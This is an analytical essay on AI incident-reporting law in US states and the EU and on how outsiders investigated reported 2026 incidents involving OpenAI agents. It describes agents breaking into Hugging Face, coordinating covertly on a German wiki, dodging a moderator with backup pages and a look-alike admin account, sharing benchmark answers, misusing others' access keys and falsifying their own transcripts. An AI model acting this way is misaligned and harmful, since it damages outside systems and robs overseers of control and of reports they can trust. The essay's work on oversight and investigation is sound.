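Two of the four state tests require a death or a bodily injury. Property damage above $1 billion is enough to meet a third, the catastrophic-harm test, but few incidents will come near that amount. In practice, an ordinary break-in could meet only the deception test. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude models took a real company's data and published malware that ran on 15 systems, would probably not be reportable. They harmed outsiders, but Anthropic's account does not describe the models deceiving Anthropic to get around its monitoring.

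The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a broader definition, which can include unauthorized access to a model's weights that results only in property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

The EU can require an incident report even when nobody has been killed or injured. The Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face. However, the AI Act's definitions take priority under the Code's glossary, so a breach probably also has to lead to one of the Act's four kinds of harm. The agents reached credentials, limited internal data and private code. That could count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of fundamental rights through a data-protection failure, depending on exactly what they took and whose it was.

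#### Does an evaluation count?

The state laws make an exception only under the deception test, and only for evaluations designed to elicit that kind of deception. For example, if researchers built a fake monitoring system to see whether a model would disable it, and the model did, the result would be exempt. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on specified pieces of software, not to make agents hide things from OpenAI or take over its package store, so the exception shouldn't apply.

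EU law is less clear. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Code has no exception for evaluations, and its signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. It could argue that the attack began in pre-market testing that the Act does not regulate, and an authority could reply that the agents went well outside the test when they attacked a real company.

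#### Does an unreleased internal model count?

The state laws cover incidents involving unreleased models. A model counts as a frontier model if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold, whether or not anyone releases it, and each state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. OpenAI's internal model, which the company described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, very probably exceeds the threshold.

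New York's act has the additional condition that the model be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A released model will nearly always meet that condition, but a prototype that only OpenAI's staff use might not, depending on where they work on it and where it runs. Illinois has no such limit in its section on incident reports.

In the EU, the prototype may fall outside the rules. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI described its model as an internal prototype. But the Code's definition of a model groups several versions together, including the most advanced, so an authority could try to treat the prototype as a version of a model already on sale. A released OpenAI model was also involved, and the Code covers incidents to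 which a signatory's model contributed indirectly. The Next Web's doubt about Europe's rules is therefore reasonable, but the question isn't settled.

#### When would the report have been due?

If the deadlines ran from the July 19 alert, OpenAI would have had to report by July 22 under the New York and Illinois rules, by July 24 under the Code and by August 3 in California. It published its notice on July 21, so none of these deadlines would have made it tell anyone much sooner.

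The deadlines would have been earlier if the signs of an Artifactory takeover that OpenAI's responders found on July 5 were enough for a reasonable belief. New York's deadline would have been July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face, and California's would have been July 20 at the latest, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour rule could therefore have produced a warning in time, but only if OpenAI had recognized what the signs meant and the state had known what to do with the report.

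Outsiders can't easily learn whether OpenAI reported anything to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. California had a reporting duty that may well have applied, but it depends on one untested clause. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said in an interview for the New York Times article republished by The Indian Express that "reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary". That isn't quite right for California, but the uncertainty about the clause makes it easy to see why he thinks reporting needs to become mandatory.

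### What the recipient can do with a report

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has claimed that existing rules often give governments a plain-language summary but no power to demand the underlying records or send investigators. This fits the state laws. SB 53 requires "a short and plain statement" of the incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words.

A company that promptly files a truthful paragraph has done what the law requires. After that, the state offices can do little under these acts. They must review what developers send them, and they may pass it on to other parts of government. In California and Illinois, they may also send it to the legislature and the governor. None of the three acts lets the office demand transcripts, question staff or inspect a company's systems after an incident. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty and use the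 lawsuit to force the company to hand over documents, but only to establish whether it broke the law.

New York could improve on this without a new statute. The state legislature authorized the responsible office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so the office could ask for a fuller follow-up report, perhaps modeled on the Code's nine items. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028, but they will check whether a large developer complies with its general safety duties, not examine particular incidents.

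Arnold's claim fits Europe less well. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, and the provider must cooperate with any investigation. EU market surveillance law also allows national authorities to demand documents and make unannounced inspections. For general-purpose models, the Commission has since August 2026 been able to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. These powers remain largely untested on AI incidents, and the national powers mainly concern systems not yet subject to high-risk duties.

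Even in Europe, the first account of the causes comes from the company. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, and the Code leaves the root cause analysis to the signatory. But the European rules do give the evidence some protection. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider under Article 73 may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Signatories to the Code must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. The state laws have no comparable rule for the logs and models involved in an incident, so these might no longer exist if an official looked for them a few months later.

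All three states must also accept reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one, and so could researchers who traced an attack to a company's agents. However, the offices only have to review developers' reports and may ignore the rest. In Europe, signatories must tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. They must also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

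### What a common format would let investigators compare

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the economic setting, and the system's data, model and task. The framework has no legal force. Governments can build the criteria into their own reporting forms, but they still decide which incidents companies must report.

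The OECD's framework has already had some influence on European law, and the European Commission has said it wants its approach to align with it. In the autumn of 2025, the Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 and a template for reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the template has five main sections and is meant to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data. Latham & Watkins says the draft guidance also deals with overlaps between Article 73 and reporting duties in other EU laws.

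If companies answered the same questions, an investigator could compare incidents to see whether the same safeguard had failed at different companies, or how long each had taken to notice. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three incidents all began in cyber evaluations that had a route to the internet. Outsiders can see that similarity now only because both companies chose to write long accounts. The four items on the state forms would show how many incidents there were, when they happened and whether they involved internal use, but almost nothing about their causes.

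A shared format still wouldn't make the rates comparable. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8 percent. AISI counted a wider range of actions, and its agents were supposed to have internet access, which Anthropic's were not, so these rates don't show that agents misbehaved roughly 2,000 times as often in AISI's tests. To compare rates, investigators would need a common definition of the event and the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong. Neither the Code's list of required contents nor the states' forms include that number.

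### Confidential reports and public ones

All three states keep the reports themselves secret. The California Legislature explained in the statute that publishing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a real concern with cyberattacks. An early, detailed account of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face would have shown other attackers how to do the same before the vulnerabilities were fixed.

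Secrecy can also make companies more candid. Two of the 44 cases in METR's collection came from companies that shared them privately and without their names attached, so at least some information reaches outsiders only on those terms. The European Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Candour is a weaker reason for secrecy when reporting is mandatory, because the company has to file either way, but secrecy still affects how much the company writes.

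The best argument for publication is that OpenAI's public notice prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own first three incidents. A confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services would probably not have led to that search. Publication also lets victims check a company's account against their own logs and lets the public see whether the government did anything.

California's compromise is unlikely to satisfy anyone who wants to investigate an incident. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a summary with useful detail would often identify the company, and a properly anonymous one may contain little more than the number of incidents.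 CalMatters (2025) points out that companies' claimed trade secrets may be redacted even from the copies California shares with legislators.

The two sides are arguing partly about different information. Secrecy is easiest to justify for technical details, though less so once the affected companies have fixed the flaws. The strongest case for publication concerns basic facts: that an incident happened, when it happened, which model was involved and what kind of system it reached. OpenAI's first notice gave the public some of those facts within two days of its alert, without explaining how to repeat the attack. A law could require a short public notice within days, a full confidential report to the authorities, and publication of most of that report once the danger has passed. None of the five sets of rules does this yet, though New York might be able to try it using its power to add publication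 requirements.

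## Investigating from outside the company

In September 2026, four researchers with no access to OpenAI used what its agents had left on public websites to reveal an incident involving those agents. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026), describes how the agents passed messages for weeks through DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. Investigators without a company's cooperation can also use victims' logs, published documents and their own tests of released models.

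### What the agents left on the German wiki

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the four researchers looked for other agents on the open internet after the attack on Hugging Face. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. A company that wants its agents to read the web without writing to it might therefore allow only GET requests, but some old software also accepts edits through GET requests. The researchers asked Kimi K3, an openly available AI model, which kinds of software have this weakness. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named UseModWiki second. DSEWiki appears to run on a version of that software.

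The researchers found the agents' posts in late August. DSEWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Thousands of new edits therefore stood out. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and published the data for others to check.

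Published counts of the agents' activity differ. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined, of which roughly 17,000 were on DSEWiki. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. According to TechSpot, the published dataset contains 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names.

The agents had to look up information on the web over several rounds, with far less time from the second round on, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*. Some received questions that other agents had already answered. The agents used the wiki to share answers and tell each other which questions might come next. They also shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

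Agents made their first test edits on another wiki's practice page on May 11 and moved to DSEWiki on May 24. The moderator noticed and began cleaning up on June 2, but in the week from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits. On June 19 they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". They also created an account with almost the same name as an administrator's. The activity stopped on June 22, except for a short burst on a different topic on July 1 and 2.

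The researchers had only the posts to go on, and they acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents did. They even had to infer the purpose of the test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes it as probably meant to measure hacking ability, whereas the researchers describe a web-research task. The shared answers fit the researchers' description better, but OpenAI would have to publish the prompts to confirm it. The posts also don't explain how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, since an agent that used the wiki would have scored better.

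### How strong the link to OpenAI was

The researchers had three main kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's:

- About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".
- About 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.
- Visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and the agents' activity then stopped abruptly.

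A hoax was unlikely, because its planner would have had to write thousands of posts on a wiki that almost nobody read, months before anyone came looking. A more plausible alternative is that a customer was running OpenAI's models on Azure. That could have produced the same usernames and addresses, so the visits are the clearest evidence that OpenAI itself was involved. This evidence is still circumstantial, because the test could have ended at about that time for another reason.

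On September 5, the day after the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Until then, the researchers had inferred this from good evidence but had not proved it.

It is much less clear when OpenAI found out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the activity stopped after the visits, which would mean somebody at OpenAI probably knew by June 22. Reuters cited two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only weeks before the report. Both could be true, because some staff may have known before officials did. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board behind the attack well before the company's incident response leaders knew of it.

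### What OpenAI has said about the wiki

OpenAI asked to see the report before publication, but Reuters and the researchers declined. The company then said it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. But it also said the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and it used its own analysis to dispute an outside researcher's claim that the activity was a hacking attempt. Both replies suggest that OpenAI had already looked into the activity.

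Withholding the report from OpenAI before publication prevented the company from getting its version out first, but it also meant nobody there could correct a mistake. In this case the main claim held up. Outsiders who are less sure who ran the agents have more reason to ask the company before publishing.

In its statement on September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, which it called the "wiki incident". It described the incident as a kind of misalignment it had disclosed before, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment, but it did not say what it had known or when.

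Four people told Reuters that attempts to investigate the agents' activity more widely had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". That denial covers only the legal team and this one incident, so it doesn't rule out resistance from others. But the four sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their account.

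Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when the report had arrived.

### Following the agents to other sites

Other researchers soon used the published posts to look for the same agents elsewhere. According to Reuters, they searched for identical strings of text, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Their counts differed, but everyone Reuters spoke to put the number of additional sites above ten. Reuters could not verify every claim.

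Fortune (2026) describes some of the researchers' findings. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa task on text-sharing sites. They also used other people's access keys to get past anti-bot restrictions on a database of public FBI crime statistics. The researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

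A matching string is good evidence that two sites hosted the same group of agents, especially if it is long and unusual. A shared topic is weaker evidence, because two companies could give their agents the same public dataset to search. Once the researchers had published the posts, anybody could copy a phrase or username from them, so a match is much stronger evidence if it was on the second site before September 4.

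OpenAI confirmed its part in the wiki incident on September 5, but volunteers were still finding new sites several days later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The confirmation may not cover these later finds, so each needs its own evidence. This kind of search also misses any agents that communicated privately or left no text behind, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how common the behaviour is.

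### What a victim's logs contain

A victim can record what agents did to its systems even if it doesn't know who sent them. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. Logs like these can show when the intruders arrived, which credentials they used, which machines they reached, what data they copied and how fast the attack moved. OpenAI's technical report says the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

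A victim has much more trouble working out who was behind the attack and why. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to identify the agents. It could not have learned from its own logs that many of them had been given impossible tasks, or that they expected a scorer to check their work. Someone who saw only the copied data could reasonably have concluded, as journalists did in early accounts, that the agents mainly wanted benchmark answers.

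Counting the agents is difficult for a victim, because several agents that share a stolen credential can look like one intruder. If the 17,600 actions cover everything that the roughly 700 attacking agents did at Hugging Face, each agent took about 25 on average. Many transcripts from the incident ran to millions of tokens, so most of what these agents read and wrote probably never reached Hugging Face.

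Some unauthorized activity looks normal in a victim's logs. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that searched Hugging Face in May for a missing file, using an access token that a user had exposed publicly. The search would have looked to Hugging Face like the work of an ordinary user with a valid token. The company could tell that an agent was responsible only with help from OpenAI or a distinctive trace to match the activity against.

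The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also detected agents on its systems. On October 5 it reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool it hosts for volunteers, and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) says that the attack was not a successful hack, but that OpenAI apparently had to learn from outsiders what its software was doing. Wikimedia could measure the effects of the activity without knowing what task the agents were working on. A small site like DSEWiki, with a volunteer moderator and no security staff, can do much less.

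### Published documents and tests of released models

Published documents can supply some of the background that logs lack. According to the ExploitGym paper, many of the benchmark's tasks could not be solved in the intended way, so a careful reader could have identified one cause of the Hugging Face incident without OpenAI's help. Comparing documents can reveal more. Willison noticed that the wiki incident overlapped with the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. Agents began using DSEWiki on May 24, and a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internal message board around May 26. The overlap suggests that OpenAI had a wider problem with agents finding ways to communicate, but it doesn't show that the same model was responsible for both.

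Outsiders can also test whether a released model would behave similarly. For the wiki case, a researcher could build a private copy of an old wiki, give a model timed research questions and read-only access to the web, and see whether it writes to the wiki. Repeating the test with a longer time limit would show whether time pressure affects the model's behavior.

Agents may start message boards too rarely for an outside researcher to observe. If they do so in one run in 10,000, a researcher who can afford 300 runs has about a 3 percent chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. It is much easier to test whether agents go along with a plan they find on an existing board. If a released model did so even half as readily as the agents in the Hugging Face attack, 20 runs with a planted message board would probably show it.

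If researchers reproduce the behavior, they have shown that the model can behave this way under the conditions of their test. A failure to reproduce it is harder to interpret, because the company may have changed the model or its safeguards since the incident. The internal research model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never available to outsiders, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and researchers can test the released version. That version may not behave as the model did in OpenAI's evaluation, which ran with reduced safeguards.

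### Public incident databases

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into a single entry. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles automatically and uses AI to summarize and classify them. Both are useful for finding past cases and articles about them, but they depend heavily on press coverage. Anthropic's January break-in could not have appeared in either until the company had found it and told the public.

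The OECD's entries on the German wiki incident also show how automated summaries can go wrong. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the incident began in May 2023, three years too early. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) treats it and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident.

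Anyone counting these entries would find three incidents, two of them in years when no such incident happened. The OECD labels the summaries as AI-generated and states that they don't represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads the data in bulk could easily miss this. A rise in the number of entries could also mean that journalists have become more interested in AI incidents, so the databases are a poor measure of how often incidents happen.

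### The risks to outside researchers

Reading a public wiki's edit history carries little legal risk, and the researchers who did so needed no account with OpenAI. The risk grows when agents leave access keys in their posts, because a researcher who tests a key may break laws against unauthorized access to computers, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Publishing an agent's posts in full can also give other people instructions for an attack.

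Testing a company's model also carries contractual risks. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which safety tests often need to do. A company could sue over this, but it is more likely to suspend the researcher's account, which could abruptly end a project.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies protect researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbor would protect them from losing their accounts. Companies worry that people who want to misuse a model would claim to be researchers. To address this, the paper proposed letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers,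 or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. It argued that companies' own access programmes are not enough, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect those who report them, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. The central body matters because a technique that defeats one company's model often works on others. In the wiki case, it could have alerted OpenAI, Microsoft and the owners of similar wikis at the same time. It would also have given DSEWiki's moderator somewhere to report the flood of edits in June, months before the researchers found it.

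Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards of up to $15,000 for techniques that reliably defeat its models' safeguards across many subjects, initially by invitation only. In 2026 OpenAI opened a public reward programme for safety flaws, including harmful behaviour by its agent products. These programmes permit researchers to look for specified flaws in specified products, but neither would help someone investigate an incident involving an unreleased model.

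The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closer to what the 2024 paper asked for. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. Companies must also have a disclosure policy that normally lets them delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the promise appears in a provision about evaluators the company has given access to, so it may not protect an outsider with an ordinary account.

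A safe harbor protects researchers but does not give them evidence. The researchers who found the German wiki would have gained almost nothing from one, because they never accessed OpenAI's systems and it would not have let them see any prompts.

### What outside evidence can establish

| Question | What outsiders can learn | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents write to a public site, and when? | Can settle | Edit histories and server logs |
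| What did agents copy or change on a victim's systems? | Can settle, if the logs are complete | The victim's logs |
| Did agents share answers with each other? | Can settle | Their posts |
| Is a released model capable of similar behaviour? | Can settle if a test is positive | Repeated tests |
| Which company ran the agents? | Can only suggest, unless the company confirms it | Usernames, network addresses, visits by staff |
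| Were the same agents active on several sites? | Can only suggest, though sometimes strongly | Matching text and usernames with early dates |
| What task were the agents working on? | Can only suggest | Posts and published benchmarks |
| When did the company find out? | Can only suggest | Visits by staff, anonymous sources |
| How common is the behaviour? | Can only suggest a minimum | Known cases, databases |
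| What exact instructions did the agents receive? | Cannot reach | Company transcripts |
| What did the agents write in their private reasoning? | Cannot reach | Company transcripts |
| Did training reward the behaviour? | Cannot reach | The company's training records |
| How many similar runs had no incident? | Cannot reach | The company's full set of runs |

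## Agreeing scope and access with the company

Prompts, private reasoning and training records stay inside the company, so investigators who need them have to reach an agreement with it. Before work begins, the two sides must agree which questions the investigators may ask, which dates and records they may study, whether they can run the model, whom they can interview, what equipment they will use and how long they have. They must also decide what happens if the investigators later need more.

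On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to examine both the agents' behaviour and the root causes of that behaviour, with enough access to run the models and analyse training data. OpenAI agreed to most of the questions about behaviour but not to an inquiry into training.

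### The seven questions

The agreement limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack? Did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and were some of them never intended as products?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
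5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misaligned behaviour?

The first six questions closely match ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the investigators found that the test did contribute, partly because many tasks were impossible. The tasks also involved flaws in existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions of that software, which led them to Artifactory.

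The added question was reasonable, but it concerned a benchmark that other people had written. The agreement excluded the question of how OpenAI's own training had led to the behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that training rewarded some of the behaviour, but nobody outside the company has been able to check how much training contributed to it.

The exclusion also kept Wijk and colleagues from investigating at least one promising lead. They reported that an OpenAI researcher had told them the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many agents accepted assignments on the message board.

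The agreement also excluded every other question, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI had investigated it well and planned the right fixes. All seven permitted questions are about the agents and their test, and none covers what people at OpenAI knew or decided.

### The dates

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The investigators' transcripts and Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off both supported the end date. The investigators could not confirm the start date, because the agreement did not let them check whether agents had gained administrator access earlier.

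Those dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face alone, but the attack was part of a longer series of events. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. Since OpenAI discussed these events in public, secrecy can't fully explain why it kept them out of the investigation, although it may have wanted to protect the details.

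The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all of the evidence came from the last seven. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had limited the investigation to a single week, which fairly describes the evidence but not the agreement. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. It came from the agent that OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator access, and it showed that agent discovering an earlier message board. OpenAI said it had erased that board's messages when it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6. For everything else before the switch, the investigators had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

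The end date made even some of the permitted questions harder to answer. By July 19, agents had administrator permissions on the computer cluster that ran Artifactory. OpenAI copied the message board the next day, so agents could have altered the record of the attack before anyone saved it. Wijk and colleagues thought this was unlikely, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

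### Records, models and interviews

The investigators depended on OpenAI's staff to retrieve records, though sometimes they could arrange a joint check instead. For example, their copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries beginning with "zz", the prefix that agents used for messages. Another 18.8 million entries in the same storage area lacked the prefix, and an OpenAI researcher helped the investigators confirm that these did not look like deliberate communication. An agreement could provide for joint checks from the start, especially if the company is reluctant to share a whole dataset.

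About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal model, which OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, even its own researchers could no longer query HPIM.

Investigators with access to a model can restart a run at a chosen point and see whether it goes the same way. When Anthropic did this with the internal model that had broken off its own attack, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the transcript alone would have made its restraint look more dependable than it was. There are good safety reasons for locking away a model that has just attacked another company, but OpenAI encrypted HPIM, which suggests that it could restore the model for supervised tests.

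The investigators at OpenAI asked to speak with researchers who were looking into the incident, and questioned nine of them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. Several said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The investigators could report this in a footnote, but they could not study the earlier boards.

Investigators would need to interview other staff to establish when OpenAI knew about the problem. The most useful witnesses would include the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the run did not need to stop, and the leaders who did not learn of the message board in time.

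### Time and equipment

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the work changed a great deal each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Write a first draft, which said they could not draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | Decode shared files and outline how the board worked, but not judge how sophisticated the coordination was |
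| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | Reconstruct the agents' large joint projects and discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

If the investigation had ended after two days, the investigators would have missed the falsified records. They would also still have thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project. They learned on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the New York Times that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days.

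Six days was still very short. The three people each had to cover about 70 transcripts a day, most of them extremely long. They used AI agents to search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, but on their last visit they did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of those searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks.

The investigators could study the logs only inside OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. They did much of their editing elsewhere, after OpenAI had sent the first partial draft to their outside accounts, so even small facts were hard to check. For example, they were away from the offices when they added a passage about which agent had assigned another to look for Hugging Face credentials, and they could give only a probable answer.

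Keeping the records on site does have a security benefit. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor has examined the design of its security controls, but attackers have still targeted its systems. Copying more than a thousand transcripts of successful hacking to another organization would give attackers another place to steal them from. A company could reduce the inconvenience without taking that risk by letting investigators return to check specific passages while they write.

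OpenAI also provided the main analysis tool, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cyber safeguards hindered the investigators' work at first, so OpenAI gave them access without the safeguards. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them analyse the full dataset in the time available.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk said in the New York Times article that the AI analysis tended to be "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Future agreements should let investigators also use another company's models and compare the results, even if the company under investigation has supplied its tools in good faith.

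### The right to ask for more

OpenAI decided whether to grant each request for more data. On August 3 the investigators proposed that it collect a wider set of records. They said they could go ahead without these records if their report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them go ahead without the records, explaining that it would need substantial extra time to collect them all.

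The investigators warned in their second full draft, submitted on August 7, that they had only a minority of the relevant agent activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample and estimated that they had roughly 30 percent. On August 12 it invited them back to study a more complete set. They sent another detailed request the next day, and on August 14 OpenAI agreed to provide most of what they had asked for.

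OpenAI may have needed those nine days to gather the data. But it also faced the prospect of METR and Redwood reporting publicly that they had seen less than a third of the relevant activity. It had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work in broad outline, whatever else it redacted. Investigators with no power to demand records can still put pressure on a company if they have a right to tell readers what they lacked.

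Writing this process into the agreement would be safer. A company could promise to answer each request within a few days, give a reason for any refusal, and let the investigators publish the request and the reason. OpenAI was cooperative, but a different company could have refused to extend the original two days without breaking any term METR has described.

### What the public still could not learn

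The scope left several important questions without an independent answer.

| Question | Why the investigators could not answer it | What the public has instead |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI's staff know, and why did they let the runs continue? | None of the seven questions concerned staff | Dates from OpenAI, without a reason for the June 27 decision |
| How badly did agents compromise OpenAI's own systems? | The agreement excluded the extent of the breach and everything after July 13 | OpenAI's report and its Black Hat talk |
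| Did agents use the message board to attack other targets? | Out of scope, unless the target was a step towards Hugging Face | OpenAI's disclosures about accounts on other services |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope | OpenAI's disclosures and the German wiki posts |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope, and HPIM was unavailable | Little direct evidence |
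| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope | OpenAI's review of its own training |
| Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped the attack? | Out of scope | OpenAI's tests, and the investigators' view that cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many actions |

The wording of an investigation's questions matters as much as the dates it covers. The June 27 alert and the July 5 discovery of an apparent Artifactory takeover both fell within the official period. A question such as "When did staff first see signs of this behaviour, and what did they do?" would have let the investigators ask about both. There was no such question, so readers have only OpenAI's account of when it knew and what it did.

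Excluding the wider pattern soon looked like a serious omission. Nine days after Wijk and colleagues published their report, outside researchers revealed the German wiki incident. Representative Ryan said OpenAI had also refused to tell him and Representative Casar about similar cases. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki when the company agreed the scope in July, so the omission may not have been deliberate. But if the scope had covered similar incidents, the investigators would at least have had a reason to ask about them.

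### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR obtained much broader terms from Anthropic a few weeks later. Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents.

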